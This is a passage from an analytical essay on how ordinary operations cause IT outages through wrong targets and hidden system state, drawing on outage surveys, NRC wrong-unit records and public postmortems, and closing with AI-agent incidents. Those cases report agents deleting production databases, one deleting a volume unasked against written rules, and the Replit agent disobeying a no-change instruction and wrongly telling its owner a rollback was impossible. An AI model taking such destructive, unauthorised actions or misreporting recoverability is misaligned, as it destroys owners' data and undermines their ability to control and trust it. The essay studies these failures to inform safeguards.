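Gunawi and colleagues point out that studies from about 15 years earlier had found much higher rates of human error. Gray (1985) attributed 42% of failures in Tandem's fault-tolerant computers to system administration, which included operators' actions, configuration and maintenance. Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson (2003) found that operator error caused 19% to 36% of failures at three internet services.

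Some of the fall in human error may be real, but the studies also used different evidence, so they don't show that automation has removed most of it. Gray worked from about 100 internal trouble tickets and Oppenheimer's group from about 600, while Gunawi and colleagues worked from news reports. An engineer has more reason to admit restarting the wrong machine in an internal ticket than a company has to admit it to a reporter.

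The newest large survey, reported in *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026), gives a far higher figure. The Uptime Institute, which studies and advises data centres, found that 92% of 220 respondents said human error had contributed to their outages, at least in a minor way. The question covered *any* significant outage in the past three years, so the 92% is a share of respondents, not of outages, although the report also describes human error as a contributor to nine in ten outages.

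The difference can be large. Suppose 100 companies have five outages each, and human error contributed to exactly one outage at 92 of the companies and to none at the other eight. Then 92% of the companies would answer yes, but human error would have contributed to only 92 of the 500 outages, or 18%.

The survey also asked how human error contributes to outages. Respondents could pick up to three answers, and 59% of the 199 chose staff failing to follow procedures. This category doesn't match outages caused by a wrong target or an unseen system state well. At S3, the employee who removed too many servers was following an established procedure, and at Atlassian the engineers had reviewed and tested their procedure.

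Even the leading cause of outages depends on the question asked. Power ranked first when Uptime asked for the primary cause of a data centre's most recent serious outage, but networks ranked first when it asked for the most common cause of all IT service outages. Among the 122 outages from 2025 that Uptime collected from news and other public sources, the leading cause was damage to fibre and cables outside the data centre. Uptime rates the accuracy of such public reports as "poor", but outsiders have no other evidence for most of the cases discussed here.

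Two student theses from Delft University of Technology use newer methods to analyze public incident reports. Rutkowski had a language model sort 7,804 reports from 2014 to 2022 by type of fault, with 92% accuracy. *Understanding Software Failures Through Incident Report Analysis* (2025) annotated and grouped reports from the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), a public collection. Neither thesis sorts reports by whether the same operation would have been harmless on another machine or at another time, but a language model could be asked to do that too.

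A model with 92% accuracy would still overstate the share of reports that involve hidden stakes if such reports were rare. Suppose 5% of reports involve hidden stakes, and the model is right 92% of the time on both kinds of report. It would correctly flag 4.6% of all reports and wrongly flag another 7.6%, so the apparent share would be about 12% instead of 5%. Researchers could correct for this if they first measured the model's errors on a sample that people had read carefully.

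### A direct count from nuclear plants

US nuclear regulators counted wrong-target errors directly. The NRC's first study included 27 events, and for the following year an NRC memo of August 1984 added 13 more. Black (1987), in *Occurrence of Events Involving Wrong Unit/Wrong Train/Wrong Component*, reports 220 events by mid-1986 and another 28 by the end of that year, for a total of 248.

The rise from 40 to 220 probably comes more from a wider definition than from an increase in errors. The first study covered undetected errors that had disabled a safety system on the wrong unit or train. The later lists also included work on the wrong component. NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-25* (1987) reports no substantial change in the rate per reactor-year.

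Many of these events fit the definition of a wrong-target error exactly. In August 1983, an electrician at the Surry plant in Virginia was supposed to do a routine job on Unit 2, which was shut down, by removing a switch from a valve. The electrician instead removed the switch from the matching valve on Unit 1, which was running at full power. A second valve still worked, so little happened.

The 1984 memo includes a French report on a similar error at the Bugey plant that April. A technician had to simulate a safety signal on valve 3 ANG 31 VL in Unit 3, which was starting up, but did it on 2 ANG 31 VL instead. Unit 2, which was at full power, shut down automatically. The valve names differed by one digit, like GitLab's db1 and db2. The technician had to walk through Unit 2's electrical rooms to reach Unit 3's, and stopped in Unit 2's. The French investigators found the labels adequate and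 suspected a moment of inattention.

A rate per reactor-year is more useful than a share of accidents, because it doesn't change when other kinds of accident become more or less common. But it doesn't give the chance of error in a single job, since a plant that does twice as much maintenance has twice as many opportunities to pick the wrong valve. The NRC noted that plants with little operating experience seemed to have higher rates. Their staff may have been less practised or had more maintenance to do. Black's memo gives no total for events of all kinds, so the NRC's count can't be turned into a share either.

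It also leaves out errors that nobody noticed or had to report. At the LaSalle plant in November 1983, an electrician put a temporary connection in the wrong panel. A second operator, who had stood with the electrician during the installation, verified the work. The error was discovered only a month later, when a ventilation system failed to start. *An Investigation of the Contributors to Wrong Unit or Wrong Train Events* (Persinko and Ramey-Smith, 1986) reports that the error that prompted the first study, at Turkey Point in Florida, went undetected through five days of incorrect checks. Either error might have been left off the list if someone had corrected it before the equipment was needed.

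The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimates that minor events and near misses may reach several thousand a year at a single reactor. The NRC's list has 248 events for the whole country over six years. Most of the minor events have nothing to do with wrong targets, but the comparison gives some idea of how many events regulators don't hear about.

### A small count from public postmortems

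The Software Engineering Lab at Brigham Young University (BYU-SE) keeps a public database of software failures. Its list by technology has 36 incidents from 2010 to 2022, each with a quotation from the company's own account. Most of the entries are too short to settle every question about an outage, so a count based on them only illustrates what a proper count would involve.

The rule used here counts an incident as a yes if it meets three conditions:

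1. A person or program deliberately carried out an operation that was meant as ordinary work.
2. The operation would have done little or no harm on the intended target, at the intended scope, or in the state that the person or program took the system to be in.
3. The failure followed from that difference.

An incident is classified as a no if its entry says the outage started in a different way, such as with a lightning strike or record traffic. It is classified as unclear if the entry doesn't give enough information to decide. The count includes facts missing from an entry when Gunawi and colleagues or an earlier section supplies them.

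Twelve incidents qualify.

| Incident | Operation | What made it harmful |
|---|---|---|
| GitLab | Emptying a database directory | The server was the primary |
| Amazon S3 | Removing servers | The command covered too many |
| AWS load balancers | Running a maintenance process | The data belonged to production |
| AWS disk storage | Moving traffic during a network upgrade | It went to a router with too little capacity |
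| Dropbox | Reinstalling machines | Some were live |
| AWS Kinesis | Adding servers | The fleet was close to a thread limit |
| Google Cloud | Maintenance | Two usually harmless settings combined with a bug |
| Stack Exchange | Changing firewall rules | A comment in the configuration was misleading |
| Travis CI, passwords | Replacing passwords | One service still had the old settings |
| Travis CI, disk images | Automatic clean-up | It deleted images that were still needed |
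| Reddit | Automatic removal of servers | The program read half-migrated data |
| Elastic, February 2019 | Replacing machines | The metrics wrongly suggested that it was safe |

Seven of the 12 cases, from Kinesis down, are hidden-state errors. Wrong-target errors such as GitLab's make better stories but are a minority even here. BYU-SE's *Amazon EC2 and Amazon RDS Service Disruption in the US East Region* summarises the AWS storage case, in which the router belonged to a secondary network meant only for traffic between storage machines. Looking first doesn't always help. BYU-SE's *Elastic Cloud Incident Report* explains that engineers consulted the service's metrics before proceeding, but the metrics didn't capture the state of individual machines or of the layer that coordinated them.

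Eight incidents are not of this kind. Four were caused by lightning at a Google data centre, a power failure at AWS in Sydney, a record number of players at Epic Games, and uneven growth of data at Foursquare. The other four are the outages at Mailchimp, Parse.ly, GoCardless in 2017, and Elastic in January 2019. BYU-SE's *Elastic Cloud January 18, 2019 Incident Report* traces the Elastic outage to rising load and a flood of reconnecting clients.

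The remaining 16 are unclear: two each from Discord and GitHub, and one each from Buildkite, Square, Cloudflare, Tarsnap, Joyent, GoCardless (2015), CircleCI, Twilio, Stack Exchange (2017), Travis CI (2017), Google Cloud Storage and Slack. Many of these quotations describe how the failure spread or how long the repair took, but not how the failure began.

The share is 33% (12 of 36) if none of the unclear incidents are of this kind, and 78% (28 of 36) if all of them are. Among the 20 clear incidents it is 60%, with a 95% interval of 39% to 78% by Wilson's method, a standard formula for small samples. Applying the same formula to the two extremes widens the range to between 20% and 88%. These intervals account only for random sampling error, and the incidents were not chosen at random.

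The outage at Buildkite, which runs software tests for other companies, is an unclear case. BYU-SE records that the company moved to a smaller database, which worked until the next daily peak and then failed. The outage could count because the engineers evidently believed the smaller database was big enough, and on a quieter service it would have been. But a daily peak is hardly a hidden fact, and the engineers made the change they intended. A less obvious fact made the failure worse. The health checks on Buildkite's servers called the database, so when it failed, the load balancer removed every server.

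The second condition causes most of the difficulty. Almost any failed change would have been harmless on *some* system, since even a badly written program works on some inputs. The rule avoids counting every failed change only because it refers to the state the operator believed the system was in, and postmortems often don't record that belief. A second person applying the rule would probably classify several incidents differently, so a serious study would need at least two people to classify each report separately and compare their answers.

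### What gets published, and where the writer stops

Companies don't publish a random selection of their outages. Gunawi and colleagues warn that small, short outages often go unreported, and that popular services get more headlines and tend to publish more detail. Reports of near misses, such as an engineer noticing "db1" in the prompt and closing the window, are rare because there is no outage to write about. VOID had nearly 2,000 reports when the security company Duo described it, and only seven were about near misses.

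A modest difference in publicity can greatly change the apparent share. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 outages involve hidden stakes, and that companies publish accounts of 30% of those and 10% of the rest, because a single command that takes down a website makes a good story. Readers would then find 60 accounts of outages with hidden stakes and 80 of other outages, so the apparent share would be 43% when the true share is 20%. If the same threefold difference applied to the BYU-SE list, the 60% among its clear incidents would correspond to 33% of all outages.

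The bias could also run the other way. When an engineer deleted the wrong thing, a company may prefer to blame a "technical issue", because the mistake is more embarrassing to describe than a lightning strike. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

An outage's classification also depends on how far back the writer traces the cause. The database's record for GitLab gives two root causes, high load on the database servers and the accidental deletion. An analyst would file the outage under traffic if they stopped at the first cause, or under human error if they stopped at the second. If they kept going, they would reach the decisions that left nobody in charge of testing the backups.

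Donnellan and colleagues give the example of a generator that fails to start because of a maintenance mistake. Companies usually record such an outage as a power failure, so Uptime treats human error as a contributing factor rather than a primary cause. Nearly every outage can be traced back to something a person did or failed to do. The 4% from Gunawi and colleagues and the 92% from Uptime could therefore describe the same set of outages, even if both used the same denominator.

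The effect is visible within a single study of nuclear events. Persinko and Ramey-Smith investigated 35 errors by visiting plants and, where they could, interviewing the people involved. They judged poor labelling to be the main contributor in 11 errors and a main or secondary contributor in 19. Labelling would therefore count as a cause of about a third of the errors if each were assigned one cause, and just over half if each could have several.

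Tracing the causes of outages further back tends to raise the count of hidden-stakes cases, because an investigator who keeps looking will often find a fact that somebody didn't know. Hindsight makes such facts look more important than they did at the time. To get a stable number, a study would have to fix the stopping point in advance, for example by considering only the last deliberate operation before the outage.

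### The share of outages and the chance for a single command

Even a perfect count of outages would not show how likely an engineer's next command is to have hidden stakes. It would show how many outages came from such commands, but it would leave out the commands that end without an outage, which are nearly all of them.

Let *N* be the number of commands a company runs in a year, *h* the proportion with hidden stakes, and *r* the chance that a command with hidden stakes causes an outage. Let *X* be the number of outages from everything else, including power failures, bugs and commands whose danger was obvious. The expected numbers then give

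share of outages with hidden stakes = *Nhr* / (*Nhr* + *X*).

Calculating *h* from the share also requires *N*, *r* and *X*, and postmortems don't give any of them. Three invented companies show how much the share and *h* can differ.

| (All figures invented) | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands a year, *N* | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Proportion with hidden stakes, *h* | 1% | 0.01% | 1% |
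| Chance that one of these causes an outage, *r* | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Outages from hidden stakes | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Other outages, *X* | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Share of outages with hidden stakes | 50% | 50% | 10% |

Companies A and B have the same share of outages of this kind, but a command at A is 100 times as likely to have hidden stakes. Company C's commands are as risky as A's, but its share is one-fifth of A's because it has more outages of other kinds. At all three companies, the share is very different from the chance that a given command has hidden stakes.

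If B's engineers could recognise the kinds of command that have hidden stakes, they could prevent ten outages a year with only 100 careful checks, and would have time to spend an hour on each. A's engineers would need 10,000 checks to prevent the same number of outages. They would also get very little warning from experience, because 999 of every 1,000 of their commands with hidden stakes cause no outage.

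A share can also rise when nothing about the commands has changed. In Uptime's annual surveys, power accounted for 54% of the most recent serious outages in 2024 and 45% in 2025. If power outages had become rarer while every other kind stayed the same, they would have fallen by about 30%, and the share of all other causes would have gone up from 46% to 55%. A reader who saw only the second change might think that engineers had become more careless. (The 2025 figure comes from 96 respondents and has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the fall itself may be partly chance.)

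To estimate *h*, researchers would have to start from commands. They could draw a random sample of commands from a company's logs and work out what each would have done in the other system states the operator could not rule out. This would include deletions that happened to run on the right server and restarts that happened to come at a quiet hour. The laboratory experiments did something similar. A real company would have to start saving more information beforehand, because logs usually record the command but not whether the last backup worked or which machine was the primary at that moment.

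## What the record predicts for AI agents

Logs of human work seldom show what the operator could see at the time. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by issuing commands and reading their results. Its errors are easier to reconstruct than a person's because its transcript can hold nearly everything it read during the task. But the six outages involved people and conventional programs, so using them to predict what agents will do requires justification.

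### The argument and its gap

The argument runs like this:

1. Agents run the same commands as human operators, on the same systems.
2. The text of a command sometimes doesn't show how much harm it can do.
3. An agent knows only what it has read, in training or during the task, and what somebody has told it.
4. So agents will sometimes run an ordinary command in a state where it does great harm.

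Agents run the same commands as people, but they don't always access the system the same way. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, a software hosting company, writes that agents tend to use the API, the interface for programs. Until April 2026, someone who deleted a disk through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. If a company puts its confirmations and delays only on the screens people use, an agent using the API has fewer safeguards than a person doing the same job.

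The six outages show that a command's text sometimes doesn't indicate how much damage the command could do. Whether this happens often depends on the proportion *h* from the previous section, which nobody seems to have measured.

The third premise is also true of people, but agents have learned from different material. Training teaches a model a good deal about what commands do in general (H in the earlier notation). A model trained on PostgreSQL's current manual may have learned that pg_basebackup waits for a checkpoint, which GitLab's engineer did not know. But no manual records which of a company's servers is currently the primary, so the agent has to check the system or ask someone for such facts about *s*.

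Because an agent can check a system before acting on it, it doesn't yet follow that agents will make these errors. We would also have to show that agents sometimes act without checking, check the wrong place, or rely on something that has changed since they checked. We can't show this from outages caused by people, because a sufficiently careful agent might always check. The evidence has to come from agents. Even with that evidence, we could conclude only that such errors will happen, not how often.

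### Where agents differ from people

Checking a server's name takes an agent almost no time. GitLab's engineer had no time for 300 checks before every command, but an agent might run them all from a script in half a minute. But running checks faster doesn't make false alarms rarer. If each check has an independent 1% chance of raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 300 checks is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The agent would face an alarm before almost every command, and would need to judge what matters, just as the engineer did.

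An agent could also have read all 97 of the emails that Knight's staff ignored. It is less certain that the agent would have raised an alarm, because it would have needed to find a written record from Knight's staff that Power Peg should no longer be on any server.

Tiredness is less of a problem for agents, which don't have to sign off at 23:00. They can also compare two long identifiers with a command. AWS's engineers found it hard to do this by eye during the DynamoDB outage.

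When a command is wrong, running it faster leaves less time to intervene. Atlassian's script ran long enough that somebody could in principle have stopped it, but one of the deletions described below took nine seconds.

Agents may also lack an operator's memory of earlier work. An engineer who moved a server last month may remember doing it, while an agent in a new session has only the files and notes that earlier sessions left.

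Warnings may work less well on agents too. Will Madden of Prisma, which makes database management tools, notes that a tool's error message often includes the option that overrides the warning, such as `--accept-data-loss`. A person might stop at the word "loss", but an agent trying to make the command succeed has learned from the message how to do it. Madden's *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (2026) promotes a new version of Prisma that drops the most dangerous commands, but his point also applies to other tools.

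People also guess, but an agent can state a guess in its transcript as confidently as a fact it has looked up, and later steps may build on the guess as if someone had verified it. Many companies also use the same few models. If a model is wrong about what a command does, it can repeat the error at every company that uses it, although a single correction to the model or the tool helps all of them.

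### How exposure grows with the number of commands

Suppose each risky command has a chance *p* of causing an outage, independently of the others. The chance of at least one outage in *n* commands is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

When *p* is small, this is close to *np* at first, then levels off towards 1 as *n* grows. The table compares a team of engineers with agents that do 25 times as much work.

| (All figures invented) | Risky commands a year, *n* | Chance of an outage per command, *p* | Expected outages, *np* | Chance of at least one |
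|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 | 18% |
| Agents, equally reliable | 50,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 99% |
| Agents, 10 times as reliable | 50,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
| Agents, 25 times as reliable | 50,000 | 1 in 250,000 | 0.2 | 18% |

In the third row, the agents are far safer per command than the engineers, yet the company is more than twice as likely to have an outage. The lower risk per unit of work is an argument for using agents, but a company that could barely survive one such outage also has to consider its overall chance of having one, shown in the last column.

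The number of commands in a single task is probably rising as well. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, defines the 50% time horizon in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which it predicts an agent will succeed half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. If an agent runs 20 risky commands for each hour of expert work (again an invented figure), a one-hour task contains 20 and a 24-hour task contains 480. At one outage per 10,000 commands, the chance of an outage is 0.2% during the one-hour task and 4.7% during the 24-hour task.

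METR's measure tracks whether agents succeed at tasks, not how much damage they cause. An agent that fails a long programming task may leave nothing worse than a program that doesn't work.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent, and errors about system state often aren't. An agent that mistakes production for staging at the start of a session may get every later command wrong. If the 50,000 commands were divided into 500 sessions of 100, and one session in 10,000 ran entirely in the wrong environment, the expected number of wrong commands a year would still be five, but the chance of any would fall from 99% to about 5%. The company would usually go years without a wrong command, then have 100 in one session.

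### Four predictions that could fail

If the argument is sound, agents' outages should resemble the human ones in more than the bare fact that they happen. The human record suggests four predictions:

1. Harmful errors cluster in repair and cleanup work, as at GitLab and Atlassian. This would be wrong if they were spread over all work in proportion to the time that agents spend on it.
2. The size of the harm depends mostly on the agent's permissions. This would be wrong if agents with narrow access did comparable damage.
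3. Owners learn the real condition of their backups only after the deletion. This would be wrong if most of them had recently tested a restore.
4. An attempted repair sometimes makes things worse, as Knight's rollback did. This would be wrong if agents reliably stopped at the first sign of trouble.

The incidents below are a weak test of the predictions, because anyone writing such a list in December 2026 can already know how the incidents ended.

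### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses on working with data. His *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026) describes losing the course platform through a mistake very similar to the human errors in the record.

Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a different website to AWS. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud servers, databases and networks. Terraform keeps a state file listing what it manages, and the command `terraform destroy` deletes what is listed there. Grigorev had put that website in the same Terraform setup as the course platform, against the agent's advice, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

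1. Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Terraform therefore found no record of any existing servers and began to create everything again.
2. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, cancelled the operation, and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.
3. While the agent was doing this with AWS's own command-line tool, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison.
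4. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the production system. Grigorev didn't notice.
5. The agent announced that `terraform destroy` would be cleaner and simpler than deleting the duplicates through AWS's tool. This seemed logical to Grigorev, who let it run.

The command deleted the network, the load balancers, all the automatic snapshots and the production database, which held two and a half years of students' work. AWS support found a snapshot that Grigorev's console didn't show, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

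This was a hidden-state error. Terraform had created the duplicates, so `terraform destroy` would have been a reasonable way to remove them if the state file had listed only them. The agent itself had made the command dangerous by unpacking the archive, so the relevant fact was probably in its own transcript. Grigorev knew what the archive described but didn't know that it was now in use. Terraform can list what it would delete without deleting anything, and that list would have included the production database.

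Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, while Grigorev blames relying too much on the agent and on untested backups. Both explanations are partly right, because the missing state file led to the cleanup, and delegating the cleanup removed the last chance for a person to read the list.

Grigorev no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. His other fixes would also make sense at a company that doesn't use agents: deletion protection, backups that Terraform doesn't manage, a shared state file, and a daily job that restores the latest backup and runs a query on it. GitLab adopted a similar daily test.

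### PocketOS and Railway, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use for reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted PocketOS's production database with one request to Railway. About 30 hours later, before anybody knew whether the data could be recovered, the founder, Jer Crane, posted a furious account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

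The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging when it found that some credentials didn't match, and it tried to fix this by deleting a volume, Railway's term for a disk. It needed an access token, a secret code that authorises requests, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. The request identified the volume only by a code beginning "3d2c42fb", which doesn't show the volume's environment or contents. Nine seconds later the production data was gone, and apparently the backups were too.

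When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model asked to explain a disaster writes a plausible explanation with hindsight, from the same transcript that everybody else can read. The transcript does show that the agent deleted the volume without first finding out what was on it.

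Railway disputed some of Crane's account in its reply. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations or environments. According to Abdelwahab, tokens restricted to one project or environment existed, but the setup process made the broadest kind the easiest to create. Crane also believed that the backups had been deleted with the volume, but Railway keeps separate disaster backups elsewhere and used its own systems to recover the data. Tom's Hardware quotes a relieved post from Crane on 27 April. By then, PocketOS had been working from a three-month-old backup and rebuilding bookings from payment records.

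Railway has since added the dashboard's 48-hour delay on deletions to its API. Had that delay been in place at the time, the loss would have been easy to reverse, regardless of the agent's assumptions.

The PocketOS agent made two errors. It was wrong about what the volume held, which is a hidden-state error, or a wrong-target error if it meant to delete a different volume. It also deleted a volume when nobody had asked it to, although Crane says written rules prohibited it from running destructive commands without a request. If the volume had belonged only to staging, deleting it would have been harmless but still unauthorized. Checking the volume's contents therefore addresses only the first error.

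### A planning command that emptied a database, July 2026

On 28 July 2026, a developer's agent wiped the live database of a personal website within about ten minutes. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* records that the agent, Claude Opus 5, ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command that compares versions of a database's structure. For this comparison, Prisma can rebuild the structure from past changes in a disposable second database, called the shadow database, which it first empties without asking. The agent had given Prisma the live database's address as the shadow database, so Prisma emptied the live database.

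The database lost all 22 tables. The most detailed account, the Russian-language *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026), reports that Prisma began rebuilding the structure from an outdated folder, so two of the tables were not recreated, even empty. The lost data included almost 130 records of software tools, as well as user accounts and reviews. The developer recovered much of the content from backups and other sources.

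Antipov writes that the agent mistook production for a temporary environment. But the agent may have known which database it was naming and not known that Prisma would empty it. In that case it was ignorant of H, not of *s*, and reading the database's name would not have helped. Reading the manual would have helped, since it warns against using the same address for the main database and the shadow database. Prisma's remedy covers both possibilities, because the new version has no shadow database to misconfigure.

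After a few minutes the agent stopped, wrote that it needed to check for damage, and told the developer what it had done. Abdelwahab had written in April that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going. Neither this case nor Knight fits that description, since this agent stopped and the people at Knight kept going.

### Replit, July 2025: an instruction that the agent disobeyed

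Not all damage results from hidden facts. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose tools write and run software. The agent deleted the production database. According to *The Register*'s story, reproduced as AI Incident Database's *Report 5578*, Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission.

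One way to distinguish the two kinds of error is to ask whether the action would have been acceptable if the agent's belief about the system had been correct. At DataTalks.Club, it would have been acceptable if the state file had listed only duplicates. At Replit, the instruction prohibited unapproved changes regardless of what the database contained, so the agent already had enough information to know it should stop. Better monitoring of system state doesn't stop an agent from disobeying instructions, but restricting permissions can limit the damage from both kinds of error.

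The Replit case may still have been partly a wrong-target error. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database", and the company began separating development and production databases automatically. Fortune (2025) reports that the company also added a planning-only mode. If the agent was treating the production database as a development copy, it had the wrong target as well as violating its instructions.

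The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked, according to Lemkin's posts in LatestLY. An owner who believed the agent might have given up on data that could still be recovered. GitLab's staff made the opposite error in 2017, when they relied on backups that did not exist.

### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025: a disputed cause

Companies don't always agree that an agent was to blame. On 20 February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make some changes, and that the tool had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". According to Reuters, the newspaper said this caused a 13-hour interruption in December 2025.

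Amazon answered that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. The interruption affected one service, which shows customers their spending, in one of Amazon's 39 regions. The Decoder quotes the company's explanation that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, since the same thing could happen with any tool or manual action.

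That last point is the first premise of the argument above, and it is probably correct. But it doesn't rule out an error by the agent. Broad permissions explain how somebody or something could delete the environment, but not why deletion looked like a sensible step. Amazon didn't say in its reply whether Kiro chose the deletion or what the engineer had asked for. Without those facts, nobody outside the company can tell whether this was a hidden-state error, a misunderstood request or a plan that the engineer approved.

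Amazon also denied the *Financial Times*'s claim that a second event had affected AWS. Employees said that AI tools received the same permissions as their operators and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, according to passages from the newspaper posted as *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Amazon now requires peer review for access to production.

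### How the predictions did

| Incident | Repair or cleanup work | Broad permissions | Condition of backups learned afterwards | Repair made things worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataTalks.Club | Yes, deleting duplicates | Yes | Yes, the snapshots went too | Yes |
| PocketOS | Yes, fixing credentials | Yes, by way of a found token | Yes | Yes |
| Prisma, July 2026 | Yes, repairing a database's structure | Yes | Partly, since backups held only some of the data | No, the agent stopped |
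| Replit | Unclear | Yes | Yes, the rollback worked after all | Not reported |
| Kiro | Unclear | Yes, by Amazon's account | Not reported | Not reported |

The fit is good, but less impressive than it looks. At DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, the harmful deletion was itself the repair, so the second and last columns partly count the same fact twice. Showing that errors cluster in repair work would also require knowing how much of agents' work is repair. If agents spent most of their time fixing things, three out of five cases would not be a cluster.

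The permissions prediction was too easy to meet, because an agent can't delete what it has no permission to delete. A real test would compare similar errors by agents with broad and narrow access, but the narrow-access errors seldom reach a newspaper. A later case doesn't provide that comparison either. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, October 2026) reported that an agent had deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* adds that the agent had access to the production server.

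The prediction about backups needs a correction. GitLab unexpectedly found that its backups were missing. At DataTalks.Club, PocketOS and Replit, the owner feared or believed that the data was gone, but a copy then turned up. In all four cases, nobody knew whether the data could be restored until they tried. Selection could also explain part of this pattern, since an owner who quickly restores a tested backup has little reason to post about it.

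### What tests of current agents measure

Tests can count successful attempts, as the Rutgers experiment did for people. Two benchmarks from 2026 measure different parts of the problem.

*MongoBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict which records a filter will match in MongoDB, a widely used database program, and checks their predictions against the real database engine. A filter only selects records, but in a delete command it determines which records are deleted. All four current models in the test misjudged filters that combined several of MongoDB's surprising matching rules. Errors depended more on which rules were involved than on the number of rules or records, and giving the models a written list of the rules helped unevenly.

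This tests H and suggests that agents' book knowledge of commands has gaps, which weakens the hope that training will make up for not checking first. Running the filter first and reading the result may not be enough, because *MongoBench* also found that a model could silently rewrite the query when passing it to the engine, so that the engine correctly answered a different query. The DynamoDB outage had a similar gap between check and action, although in that case the system changed in between.

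*ClawsBench* (2026) has agents work in five simulated office services and compares the services' databases before and after each task. It checks, for example, whether an email went to the right person or a file to the right folder, and deducts points for unsafe changes. An agent that deleted the wrong file and reported success would still lose points, because its report doesn't affect the score.

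A benchmark of this design could test for hidden stakes by running each task in two versions that look the same at the start. The volume to be deleted would belong to staging in one version and production in the other. An agent that always deletes or always refuses would get one of them wrong, so an agent would have to check the volume to get both right. The difference in its behaviour between the two versions would show how much it relies on the system's state rather than the task's wording.

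Automatic checks before each command may help less than their names suggest. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes a gate that checks a command against the installed tools and refuses it if, for instance, it uses an option that doesn't exist, which is a common error in guessed commands. The gate would still allow `terraform destroy`, because it is a valid command.

### Why incident reports cannot rank agents against people

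*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a collection by the security company Cyera, lists 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. The list doesn't show whether agents are more dangerous than the engineers they work for, because nobody has counted the commands that did no damage.

Suppose people caused 1,000 comparable cases in the same period. The agents' error rate would then be 1.7 times the human rate if they ran a tenth of all risky commands, but less than a fifth of the human rate if they ran half. Amazon's statement that it has seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools is weak for the same reason, unless the company has counted the commands run by agents and by people and compared their error rates.

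Even the count of 188 depends on who assigns the blame. Grigorev watched the agent propose `terraform destroy` and let it go ahead, so an analyst could classify the case as either human error or agent error. Amazon and the *Financial Times* classified one event differently. As agents enter more of the commands, errors that are purely human or purely the agent's will become harder to find.

The users differ too. GitLab's engineer was a professional working on a company's main database, while the developer in the July 2026 case was a self-described "vibe coder" (someone who has AI write most of the code) working on a personal site. Abdelwahab says people who build on Railway through agents have a much wider range of experience than its earlier customers. Agents will look worse than they are if less experienced people give them more access and keep fewer backups, and better if companies give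 them only easy jobs. Selective publicity probably also makes agents look worse while such accidents are still novel.

A fair comparison would randomly assign tasks from the same set to agents and engineers, give both the same permissions on copies of a real system, and count every attempt. It would need to record the transcript and the state of the system at each command, including which server was the primary and when anyone last restored a backup. Researchers would need to repeat it every few months, because a result for one model may not hold for the next.
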